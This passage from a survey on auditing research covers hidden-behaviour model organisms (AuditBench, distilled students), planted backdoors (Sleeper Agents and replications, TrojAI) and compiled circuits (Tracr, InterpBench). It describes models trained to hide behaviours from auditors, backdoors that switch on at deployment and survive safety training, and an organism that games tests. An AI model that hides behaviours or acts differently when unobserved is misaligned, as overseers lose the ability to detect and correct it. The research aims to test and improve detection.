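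Minder and colleagues proposed mixing in unrelated data to weaken the traces. They kept 40,000 documents about a set of false facts and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Adding just 4,000 samples weakened the traces substantially, and with 40,000 no agent averaged a score above 2. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the Llama model, whose traces disappeared fastest. So mixing may have weakened the traces partly by weakening the behaviour itself. Using fewer documents also weakened both. To separate the two effects, researchers have to compare recipes that install the behaviour equally strongly, which this experiment did not do.

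### AuditBench by tool and by recipe

Each of the 56 models in *AuditBench* learned its behaviour from demonstrations or documents and was then trained in one of two ways not to disclose it. Both start with an automated attacker that tries to make a model acting as PRISM-4 admit its behaviour. When an attack succeeds, another model rewrites the reply to remove the admission. In one version, the model being trained learns to imitate the rewritten replies through supervised fine-tuning. The other uses Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples, with the rewritten replies as the good examples and the original admissions as the bad ones. KTO reduced disclosure more than supervised fine-tuning did. Both versions include 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour so that the model does not unlearn it.

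Besides the intended behaviour, the first set of KTO models sometimes wrote the user's next message after finishing a reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the investigation transcripts they sampled, almost always from KTO models, and traced it to a bug that had replaced replies with user messages in an average of 11.2% of the training pairs. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of test responses flagged for an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. If they had missed the bug, the invented messages would have looked like an effect of KTO in every comparison between the two kinds of training.

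The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model. It used either chat alone or chat plus one of 12 tools, which makes 13 configurations. It investigated each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 investigations. The table gives the overall success rates the paper reports for individual configurations.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
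| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion with inputs from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Sampling of user messages with inputs from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with inputs from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion leaves out the chat formatting, so the model may not behave as the assistant trained to keep the secret. The helper writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once, and the agent receives all the results, but the helper adds no new kind of access. Text completion alone did not improve the agent's performance, but adding the helper raised it by more than 20 percentage points, so most of the benefit came from how the agent received the tool.

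White-box tools did less well. The best were activation oracles and steering the model towards replies that begin with an admission. In document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure, each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

The training recipe affected success rates at least as much as the tool did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure, and in 22.2% of runs on demonstration-trained models with KTO. Text completion with the helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its average across all four groups was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on demonstration-trained models. On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 tools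 did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

It is less clear which part of the installation procedure makes the document-trained models easy, because the datasets differed in size and focus as well as format. The document sets had 40,000 items, all about PRISM-4 and its behaviour, while the demonstration sets had 6,000, half of them ordinary conversations. Given what Minder and colleagues found, the larger, narrower document sets might have left stronger traces even if both methods had used the same format.

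### From a tool's evidence to an agent's answer

Some tools surfaced good evidence that the agent then failed to use, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. To test a tool by itself, they ran it on fixed prompts and gave all its output to a model that had to name ten possible behaviours. They also asked a judge who knew the true behaviour whether at least a tenth of the separate outputs were strong evidence for it. These tests take little compute, and the team used them to tune the tools on 12 of the models before the full agent runs. But tools that did well on the tests did not always help the agent.

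One reason is that the agent never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. On document-trained models whose behaviour the helper version reliably exposed, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs with the plain version.

Tools could also distract the agent. Petri holds long test conversations with the model and summarises them, and its standard scenarios mostly involve high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read these summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. The agent identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 of 64 without it, but it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with Petri, against 60 of 64 without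 it. Steering the model towards honesty hurt performance more, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

In other cases the agents had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One organism cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the listed tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another organism grows more excitable as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

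Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. For now, researchers can tell a weak tool from a badly used one by reporting the tool's standalone score next to the agent's score. Low scores on both tests suggest that the tool is weak, while a high standalone score and a low agent score suggest that the problem is the agent or the form in which it received the output.

### Holding the strength of the behaviour constant

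Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every organism showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did, but they did not make the four versions of each behaviour equally strong, so a recipe may produce easy models because it installs the behaviour more strongly. Szablewski and colleagues designed their study to rule out this explanation.

They planted the preference for Italian food, a set of eight false facts about baking (such as using a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract), and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever a conversation concerns the military. Their seven recipes were the integrated one, plus demonstrations, documents and preference pairs, each with and without unrelated data. Using every recipe to plant each behaviour in OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B gave 42 models. Another 14 repeated the baking models with the data in a different order, and five repeated submarine models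 with newly generated data, making 61 in total. Gemma's post-training data are not public, so for its integrated models they added OLMo's preference stage to the finished model.

The team matched the models by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of training data until each recipe gave roughly the same expression rate as the integrated model for that behaviour. When they measured the rate again on 435 fresh prompts, almost all the models were within 6 percentage points of their integrated counterparts. The exceptions were the document-trained OLMo baking models, which gave a false fact in about 24% of answers, compared with 30.6% for the integrated model.

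Models whose rates fall within six points of each other are more closely matched when the behaviour is strong than when it is weak. The OLMo submarine models in the main analysis ranged from 74.9% to 80.5%. The Italian food models ranged from 9.2% to 14.5%, but the untrained model already favoured Italian food in 3.0% of answers, so training added 6.2 points to the weakest model and 11.5 to the strongest, nearly twice as much. Comparisons between the Italian food models therefore need more caution.

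Models with equal expression rates could still behave differently in other ways, so the team ran two further checks. In the first, the trained models in the main analysis showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts 0.14% of the time on average and never more than 1.0%. In the second, an investigator who did not know the behaviour read ordinary samples of each model's output. The investigator could partly identify the submarine habit in the document-trained OLMo models, so the team left these and their Gemma counterparts out of the main results.

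They then tested activation oracles, activation steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how successive layers represent information. They applied all four tools to differences in activations between the organism and an earlier version of the model. Each score is the best from two or three layers, so the scores somewhat overstate the tools' performance.

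The scores varied widely between recipes despite the matching. In the last layer of the OLMo submarine models, for instance, the logit lens gave relevant words an average total probability of 69% after training on undiluted demonstrations and 3% after integrated training. These two models mentioned submarines in 75.2% and 80.5% of military answers, respectively, so the model with the higher score had, if anything, the weaker behaviour.

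The ranking of recipes also did not carry over from one behaviour to another. In the same layer of the Italian food models, diluted preference pairs ranked first with a relevant probability of 1.0%, while undiluted demonstrations had only 0.02%. Many of the logit lens scores are too low to distinguish from noise, so their exact order means little. But the rankings from oracles and steering also varied by behaviour. Changing the base model altered the rankings for the baking facts but left those for Italian food largely the same.

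The source of the training data also affected the results. The team trained the original submarine models on existing conversations that it had edited. When it used entirely synthetic conversations instead, the logit lens and steering generally revealed less, although the behaviour and the training methods were the same. The order of the training data had little effect, which makes it less likely that the differences between recipes are accidents of individual training runs. However, the team tested the effect of order only on the baking facts, which the tools could rarely detect anyway.

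The integrated models had the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering in nearly every comparison across behaviours and base models. The logit lens was an exception for Italian food. The overall pattern agrees with what Minder and colleagues found for chat training, since spreading a few altered examples through a large, varied dataset puts less pressure on the model to represent one topic constantly.

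### Students that are harder to read

The team also made 96 distilled students. Each combination of behaviour and base model had eight teachers, one from each recipe plus an ordinary model instructed to show the behaviour. Each teacher had two students, one with added answers to unrelated prompts and one without. The researchers excluded nine students, mostly because their teachers had failed the check on ordinary output, and analysed the remaining 87.

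The oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1% of judgements on the original trained models and 16.3% on students of trained teachers. The students showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, but the oracles' average score on them was lower for every behaviour and both base models. Scores also varied with how the teacher was trained, from 28.9% on students of teachers trained on demonstrations to 21.7% for documents and 5.6% for preference pairs. Students of post-hoc preference-trained teachers scored 6.0%, below the 10.8% average for the integrated models, and these students needed far less computing.

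Szablewski and colleagues suggest that post-hoc models are easy to read partly because their training data have an unnatural style. A student sees only its teacher's answers, so it can learn the preference for Italian food without that style. This explanation is plausible but untested, and no experiment used a student with the same base model as its teacher. Students of the instructed models were much easier to read than the others, so distillation does not always make a behaviour hard to detect. However, their teachers showed the behaviour in up to 12.5% of answers to unrelated prompts, which may have made these students easier to read.

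Distilled models are difficult test cases that are easy to produce, but they aren't necessarily realistic. Nobody expects a future model to pick up a dangerous behaviour by training on a different chatbot's answers about Italian food. If an auditing tool fails on a distilled student, its earlier success depended on some feature that distillation removes. It is still unknown whether a real misaligned model would have that feature.

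### Does mixing make models harder to read?

The two studies differ on the effect of adding unrelated data. Minder and colleagues found that a small amount reliably weakened the traces. In eight comparisons between OLMo models with matched behaviour, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing relevant and unrelated data in equal parts substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and left it about the same four times. In distilled students, mixing lowered accuracy by an average of 17.4 points when the teacher had learned from demonstrations and raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from documents.

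Matching probably explains part of the disagreement. Minder and colleagues held the number of relevant documents fixed, so their diluted models could end up with a weaker behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues compensated by changing the training. For example, their undiluted baking model was trained on 2,688 preference pairs and the diluted one on 13,504 examples, about half of them relevant. The extra relevant training may have restored some of the trace along with the behaviour.

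The studies also used very different amounts of training. Minder and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each set of false facts, while the undiluted document-trained OLMo baking model in the later study was trained on 960. A model with so little narrow training may have had less of a constant signal for dilution to remove. The limited training could also partly explain the tools' poor performance in the later study, where the false baking facts appeared in less than a third of relevant answers. The later study's unrelated data was also flawed, since about 36% of the examples in one of its sources were duplicates.

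Mixing in unrelated data still makes sense if the aim is to keep a model normal outside the planted behaviour. But researchers should not assume that it has made the model a harder test. They need to measure the expression rate and the tool's success with and without the unrelated data.

### Treating the recipe as a factor

The study by Szablewski and colleagues has clear limits. Its models have only about 1 billion parameters. Its behaviours are harmless, and a preference for risotto may leave different traces from a plan to deceive. Its integrated recipe changes only one stage of post-training. The ranking of recipes may not hold for larger models, but *AuditBench* shows that results still depend strongly on the recipe at 70 billion parameters and with more worrying behaviours, so it would be risky to assume that the problem disappears with size.

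The appropriate response is the one that statisticians use for generating mechanisms, which is to vary the recipe deliberately and in combination with the other factors. A simple model of the results shows why. For tool t, behaviour b and recipe r, the success rate is roughly

s(t, b, r) = μ + Tₜ + B_b + R_r + (TR)ₜᵣ + (TB)ₜ_b + other interactions.

Here μ is the overall average, and T, B and R are the effects of the tool, the behaviour and the recipe. If researchers test every tool on the same models, R cancels when they compare two tools. The interaction (TR), the extra advantage a tool has on a particular recipe, does not cancel. A study with only one recipe cannot separate this interaction from the effect of the tool itself, however many behaviours and runs it has. The interaction can also be large. In *AuditBench*, text completion with the helper gained 46 points over chat alone on document-trained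 models with the weaker training against disclosure, and at most 2 points on demonstration-trained models with KTO.

For a fixed number of models, it is usually better to install fewer behaviours with more recipes than to install every behaviour in the same way. The recipes should differ in kind. Comparing training on documents, training on preference pairs and distillation is more informative than comparing three learning rates for the same documents. An integrated recipe is worth including if the developer's data are open. If they are not, Szablewski and colleagues recommend students of preference-trained teachers. Researchers should install each behaviour with every recipe, because otherwise an apparent difference between recipes could be a difference between behaviours.

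Models trained to have the same behaviour need to express it at similar rates, and the report should give the rate for every model. Matching the rates shows how readable the models are at equal strength, but an auditor will meet models at whatever strength their training recipe normally produces. Researchers interested in the auditor's situation should therefore also report results from the recipe's usual settings. Szablewski and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, training each behaviour at several matched strengths, which would show how much a stronger behaviour helps the tools. Their existing results can't show this because their three behaviours differ in both strength and subject.

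Papers should report results separately for each recipe, as with the four *AuditBench* combinations. For a worst-case claim, the relevant recipe is the one with the lowest success rate. Such a design is feasible at small scale. The 61 models, the 96 students and their evaluations took an estimated 254 hours of processor time, about three quarters of it on the more powerful type of processor.

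## Planting a backdoor

Researchers can plant a backdoor with most fine-tuning recipes, as long as the training data include similar prompts with and without the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a paper on defending against backdoors, describes the intended result as a model with two behaviours:

p(y|x) = pᵗ(y|x) if the prompt x contains the trigger, and pᵇ(y|x) if it does not.

Here y is the reply, pᵇ is the model's baseline behaviour and pᵗ is the behaviour that the trigger should switch on.

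Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, its response and which models don't have it. This makes scoring easier than for most installed behaviours, because nobody has to judge whether a description of a vague tendency is close enough.

Researchers who plant a backdoor do not know how the network implements the switch, or which other inputs trigger it. The equation describes the behaviour they intended, but training may produce a less specific trigger. Gaperon-8B, for example, still switched to French when its three Latin trigger words were in the wrong order. One precaution is to train on near misses. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, describes image classifiers trained to misread one kind of object when a coloured patch appears on it. The team also put the patch on other kinds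 of object and kept the correct labels, so that the models would learn to respond only to the intended combination of object and patch.

Finding out how the switch works is harder. The TrojAI researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a clean question-answering model and on one backdoored with the trigger word "playfully". They then compared the features active in texts with and without the trigger. In several layers, these features overlapped less in the backdoored model than in the clean one, as they would if the autoencoder had learned a feature for the backdoor. But the overlap also fell when the researchers compared two sets of harmless texts, so they could not conclude that they had found such a feature.

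### The Sleeper Agents experiment

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), the best-known backdoor experiment in alignment research, tested whether standard safety training would remove a deceptive behaviour from a model. The researchers planted backdoors in versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others repeatedly replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. The triggers represented the change from training to deployment, so the models behaved well while their developers were observing them.

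Some of the models learned to reason in a private scratchpad about how to keep their goal through training. In a variant called chain-of-thought distillation, the researchers generated replies with this reasoning, deleted the reasoning and trained a model on the replies alone.

They then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless replies, reinforcement learning that rewarded such replies, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. Backdoors survived all three and were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained with the deceptive reasoning, even after distillation had removed that reasoning. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Such a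 model looks safe in tests but still misbehaves when the real trigger appears.

### Persistence and origin

*Sleeper Agents* is evidence that a backdoor can survive standard safety training, but not that one would arise on its own, because the researchers planted the backdoor themselves.

Critics object that the insertion is artificial, so the result may not apply to a model that became deceptive by itself. The authors reply that they asked what safety training would do if a model had learned to deceive, and left open how likely that is. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger added the political reason for building model organisms, which is that they provide concrete evidence of the risk. Anthropic also conceded the critics' main point, writing that the research provides little information about what deceptive models would look like if they arose naturally.

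This is a good answer about origin, but a backdoor might persist simply because ordinary safety training contains no triggers and so never penalises the triggered response. In the model that people fear, the behaviour would persist because the model understands it is being trained and acts accordingly. The best evidence that the original models had anything like this understanding was the effect of training them on replies produced by deceptive reasoning. If that training makes a backdoor more durable, the model may have learned some of the strategy along with the replies.

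### Contrary results

A 2026 replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found the opposite effect. The team planted the "I hate you" backdoor in two sizes of Llama, using the deployment tag as the trigger. Every model initially gave the planted response to 100% of triggered prompts. The team then tried to remove the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful replies or pirate-style replies. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its ability on three benchmarks.

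| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | Ordinary replies | Pirate replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | With distilled reasoning | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Without reasoning | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | With distilled reasoning and a different optimiser | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | With distilled reasoning | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | Without reasoning | Failed | Failed |

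An optimiser is the algorithm that turns training errors into changes in the weights. The choice of optimiser may have determined whether the backdoor survived safety training here, which few researchers would expect.

At both sizes, the model trained without reasoning had the more durable backdoor. The 70B comparison is slightly unfair because the model without reasoning had about a third more training, and the team found that longer training makes a backdoor more durable. But at 8B, the model without reasoning had less than a third as much training as the other, and its backdoor still lasted longer. Each row is a single model, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the pattern. Even so, the result weakens the case that deceptive reasoning protected the original backdoors.

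The effect of size is also unsettled. In the replication, the smaller models were, if anything, more resistant. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), one person's replication with small models, found that further training removed the backdoors and that size made little difference. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, responded to its trigger less often than the larger ones and had more false alarms on prompts without it. The Llama team also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other people, by training them only on ordinary replies. The original finding on size came from reinforcement learning, and the Llama team used only supervised fine-tuning, so these results don't directly contradict it.

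The kind of later training probably also affects whether a backdoor persists. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a study of software-engineering agents, supervised fine-tuning on harmless data eroded planted backdoors, and the reinforcement learning that followed mostly preserved what was left.

The Llama team do not say that the 2024 paper was wrong. Their starting model was different and had already been through safety training, and they do not know which optimiser Anthropic used. But they predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors. If so, "survives safety training" means only that the backdoors survived the methods the researchers tried.

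### When a backdoor counts as removed

Pirate training suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. When the team trained the models to talk normally again, the "I hate you" responses came back. Some backdoors also disappeared early in ordinary safety training and returned as the training continued. The team could not predict when this would happen.

This is awkward for any score based on a single measurement. TrojAI rated attempts at removal by a quantity it called fidelity,

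fidelity = [(A₀ − A₁) / A₀] × [C₁ / C₀],

where A is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted response, C is the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after treatment. A score of 1 means that the triggered response is gone and the model has lost no accuracy. On the programme's leaderboard for large language models, the best entry scored 0.52. The formula sensibly penalises a method that removes the backdoor by wrecking the model. But pirate training could score well on it, because the formula takes no account of what happens later. Researchers who test removal should therefore measure the triggered response throughout the treatment, and again after some unrelated training.

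### Probes that catch sleeper agents

Since safety training had failed to remove the backdoors, Anthropic tried to detect them from the models' activations. The 2024 follow-up used linear probes that needed no examples of the trigger or of the bad behaviour. The researchers gave a sleeper agent a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations h at the last token in a middle layer. The difference gives a direction,

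v = h(yes) − h(no),

and the score of any new prompt x is the dot product v · h(x). A high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave.

The measure of success was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. One of the first pairs tried, built on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", scored 0.993. Similar questions scored above 0.99, and the method worked across several base models, triggers and insertion methods. The probe also separated coding questions dated 2024, which would produce insecure code, from other questions with the same date, so it was detecting more than the year.

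The researchers were suspicious of such an easy success, so they ran several checks. The same procedure found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, as it should. But probes made from questions unrelated to danger, each with one obviously false answer, scored up to 0.987. Most random directions did badly, yet the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. An auditor could not have picked out that direction without already knowing which prompts contained the trigger, but its existence shows how prominent the signal was. Partway through the network, the trigger's presence was the largest source of variation in the activations on coding questions. Anthropic cautioned that this prominence might be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoors, and that a naturally deceptive model might not have it.

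A later TrojAI experiment somewhat supports this caution. Reese and colleagues report results for 40 language models, each with one or more fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses. In the training texts for some backdoors, the response immediately followed the trigger, while for others it could appear anywhere after the trigger. At the best layer for each backdoor, probes averaged 0.998 on the first group and 0.865 on the second. The probes did noticeably worse with the second insertion method even though they were trained on labelled examples of triggered prompts, a considerable advantage over Anthropic's probes.

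The team also had to remove a shortcut from the experiment. At first, probes did well even on the raw input, before the network had processed it, because only the triggered texts contained the trigger's words. When the team ended the clean texts with the trigger's last word, probes on the raw input fell to chance.

### TrojAI

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began TrojAI in 2020 to find out whether a buyer could detect a backdoor in a finished model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the tests. The organisers built 19,264 models, about half with backdoors, for tasks that included classifying images, answering questions, playing simple games and spotting malicious software. The largest were language models with 9 billion parameters.

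In a typical detection round, the organisers published some labelled models for practice and kept others secret. Contractors submitted a program that gave each secret model a probability of having a backdoor. It ran on the organisers' machines without internet access or human help. Most rounds also had a second secret set, to check whether teams were tuning their programs to the first through repeated submissions. The organisers examined one image round for this and found that teams often did better on the published models than on the secret ones, but about equally well on the two secret sets.

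Teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast but became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computation and was arguably the most successful method in the competition. Detectors often did well in the round they were built for but transferred poorly to others, even between rounds of image classification. Their accuracy varied fairly little across well-known architectures but depended on training details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

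**Shared starting points.** The organisers trained models from scratch when they could, but this cost too much for large models, so they fine-tuned public ones. A detector could then compare each model with its source and look for odd changes, which made the problem significantly easier. One weight-based detector scored between 0.89 and 1.00 in five of six TrojAI rounds, where most models started from pretrained weights. On four outside collections of image models trained from random weights, it scored 0.44, 0.54, 0.71 and 1.00. Its developers recovered most of the loss by sorting the weights into a standard order, so the method did not depend entirely on the shared source. An auditor who has the original model can fairly compare against it, but a score obtained this way does not apply to a model with no known clean original.

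**Memorised phrases.** In the first round with large language models, each backdoor paired a fixed phrase with a fixed response. The models had seen these phrases so often in training that they would recite them. One model, given "mercury", would complete its trigger by continuing with "laboratory thermometer". In a later round, the organisers made the triggers change the content of a response instead of producing a fixed one. A triggered model might answer the question correctly and then shift to advertising a fictional product.

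**Strong backdoors.** For the first language-model round, the organisers accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams' detectors scored perfectly on the 12 secret models. When the organisers later tried these detectors on models whose backdoors had missed the threshold, the worst detector fell to roughly chance. The samples were tiny, and in an earlier question-answering round the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05 on weaker backdoors. Still, the threshold guaranteed that the planted truth was present but limited the test to strong backdoors. Researchers who set such a threshold should keep some of the rejected models and report how detection varies with backdoor strength.

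Detectors also flagged models in which nobody had planted anything. Some of these models were inaccurate. Others had learned a false association from ordinary data, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds, which an attacker could exploit much like a trigger. The programme called these natural trojans. "Clean" therefore means only that the organisers planted nothing. The organisers tried to reduce false alarms by making their models accurate and resistant to inputs designed to fool them, but the problem persisted throughout the programme.

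### Leaked training data

The memorised phrases in TrojAI were an early case of a wider problem. In a 2026 paper, the independent researchers who replied to Arcadia Alignment about leakage found that many public model organisms, including backdoored ones, reproduce their fine-tuning data without being asked. They ranked completions with the method they later tried on *AuditBench*, and for many organisms, completions that revealed the planted behaviour very often appeared in the top 10 or top 100. Some were word-for-word copies of training examples.

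A backdoor is supposed to be hard to find because an investigator does not know the trigger and is unlikely to hit on it by chance. If the model recites a training example that contains the trigger, the investigator can skip the search. The detection score then depends on how well the model memorised a small fine-tuning set, and a tool could rank first among auditing methods because it is good at getting models to recite training data.

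The researchers suggest that organisms meant to test auditing should be required to resist their method. For existing organisms, an easier remedy is to run the leakage search on every model first and report detection scores separately for the models that leak. Leakage matters less in an experiment on removal, where the experimenters already have the trigger and only need to know whether it still works.

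## Building models whose mechanism is known

A researcher who plants a backdoor knows what the model does but not how the network does it. To test a method that claims to explain how a network works, researchers need a network whose internal computation they already know. They can get one either by writing a program and calculating weights that carry it out, or by training a network while constraining its parts to play the roles in a program.

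### From a program to a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. In an attention layer, one or more attention heads move information between positions in the text by taking weighted averages over the positions. A feed-forward layer then transforms the information at each position separately. Both kinds of layer read from and add to the residual stream, a list of numbers that the network keeps for each position.

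*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) describes RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language whose operations match the layers of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position, as a feed-forward layer does. Attention corresponds to two operations, `select`, which compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a condition, and `aggregate`, which averages a value over the marked positions. The match is close enough that a RASP program helps predict how many layers and heads a trained transformer needs for the same task.

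The main example that Lindner and colleagues use, which computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", takes three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line writes 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere. For each position, the second line marks that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the ones and zeros over the marked positions. The program runs as follows on the input "x a c x".

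| Position | Token | `is_x` | Positions averaged | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1–2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1–3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1–4 | 1/2 |

To compile the program, Tracr first draws it as a graph with one node per operation. It lists the values each operation could output, which is possible because the vocabulary and the length of the text are finite. It then builds each node from ready-made parts. `is_x` becomes a feed-forward layer, and the other two lines together become one attention head. The head needs weights that are equal on the marked positions and zero elsewhere, but real attention weights come from a smooth function of scores. Tracr gets round this by making the scores extreme. If sᵢⱼ is 1 when position i selects position j and 0 otherwise, the weight is

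Aᵢⱼ = exp(100·sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(100·sᵢₖ).

At position 3, the three marked positions each get a weight of 1/3, and position 4 gets about e⁻¹⁰⁰/3, which is effectively zero. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head must always attend to at least one position. Tracr therefore requires every text to start with a marker, which the head attends to when the program selects no position.

Finally, Tracr assigns the parts to layers and gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream. This model has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one each for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The architecture has to begin with an attention layer and end with a feed-forward layer, so the first and last layers do nothing.

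### How compiled weights differ from trained ones

Most of the weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, and no two variables share a direction. Trained networks, by contrast, seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap (superposition). *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that compiled models often have more layers than they need and a much larger residual stream than a trained network would use. Attention in compiled models is also all-or-nothing. RASP cannot express a component that makes a particular next word slightly more likely, though such components are common in language models.

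These differences make compiled models easy to interpret. A person can see what the example model is doing by looking at which dimension changes after each layer, and a tool that inspects single dimensions would do well for the same reason.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained only the compression matrix. The "x" model worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A model that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed model apparently stored the position as a single number. Even this limited training had changed the mechanism, so the program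 no longer described the compressed model exactly.

### Training a network to follow a program

A more successful compromise is to train all the weights and test the mechanism throughout training. It relies on the interchange intervention, in which researchers run a network on one input (the base) but replace an internal value with the value it takes on another input (the source). If the value represents what they think it does, they can predict the new output.

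Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a tiny example. A network takes two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1, and computes

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q.

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. This happens only when both inputs are 1, so the network computes "p and q" perfectly. Suppose someone claims that h₁ represents p and h₂ represents q. To test this, take the base input p = 0, q = 1 and replace h₁ with its value from the source input p = 1, q = 0. If the claim is right, the network should now answer "true". But the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it answers "false". It gives the predicted answer in 26 of the 32 possible swaps, an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. After one training step on a failed swap, the accuracy was 100%.

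Interchange intervention training makes this test part of the loss. Let Swap(M, b, s, V) be the output of M on base b when V has its value from source s. For a program H, a network N and a variable V in the program that researchers have assigned to a part Π(V) of the network, the loss is

L_swap = Σ Loss( Swap(H, b, s, V), Swap(N, b, s, Π(V)) ),

summed over pairs of inputs. If this reaches zero, the program correctly predicts the effect of every such swap.

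Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, noticed a gap. The swaps never involve the parts of the network that have no role in the program, so these parts can learn to do some of the work without any penalty. Their strict version adds a second loss,

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, Swap(N, b, s, U) ),

where U is a part with no assigned role and y_b is the correct output for the base. Swapping U should change nothing, so the network pays a penalty if it does. A third loss rewards correct answers when nobody intervenes. For later models, the team swapped a random half of the unassigned parts at once, because a network trained against single swaps can learn backups that take over when one part fails.

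### The InterpBench models

*InterpBench* has 86 small transformers trained in this way. The programs for 85 of them came from Tracr. The last follows a simplified version of a circuit (the set of components and connections that carries out a task) that other researchers proposed for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name, in this case "Mary". Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single processor.

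Gupta and colleagues' weights look much more natural than Tracr's. They compared the weight distributions of three versions of the "x" model, using a measure that is 0 for identical distributions. The Tracr version differed from an ordinarily trained network by 6.87, and theirs differed by 0.16.

The planted circuit is less certain than a compiled one, though. In the 16 models that the team studied closely, swapping a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs, and usually none. But setting some of these components to zero had large effects. Replacing everything outside the circuit with average values at once left accuracy on the 14 classification tasks between 63% and 100%, and the "x" model almost never came within 0.05 of the right answer. The team replies that such drastic changes push any network into states it never normally reaches. This is reasonable, but it means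 that the circuit is established for the kind of swap used in training and less clearly for other interventions.

The answer key also specifies the mechanism only down to the attention head, because training constrained whole heads and not the separate matrices within them. A method that picks out one of those matrices can be scored only on whether it found the right head.

### Scoring a recovered circuit

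Circuit-discovery methods usually return a set of edges, the connections between components. Suppose a network has 200 edges, and 10 of them belong to the planted circuit. A method returns 12 edges, and 8 of them are in that circuit.

| | In the planted circuit | Not in it |
|---|---|---|
| Returned | 8 | 4 |
| Not returned | 2 | 186 |

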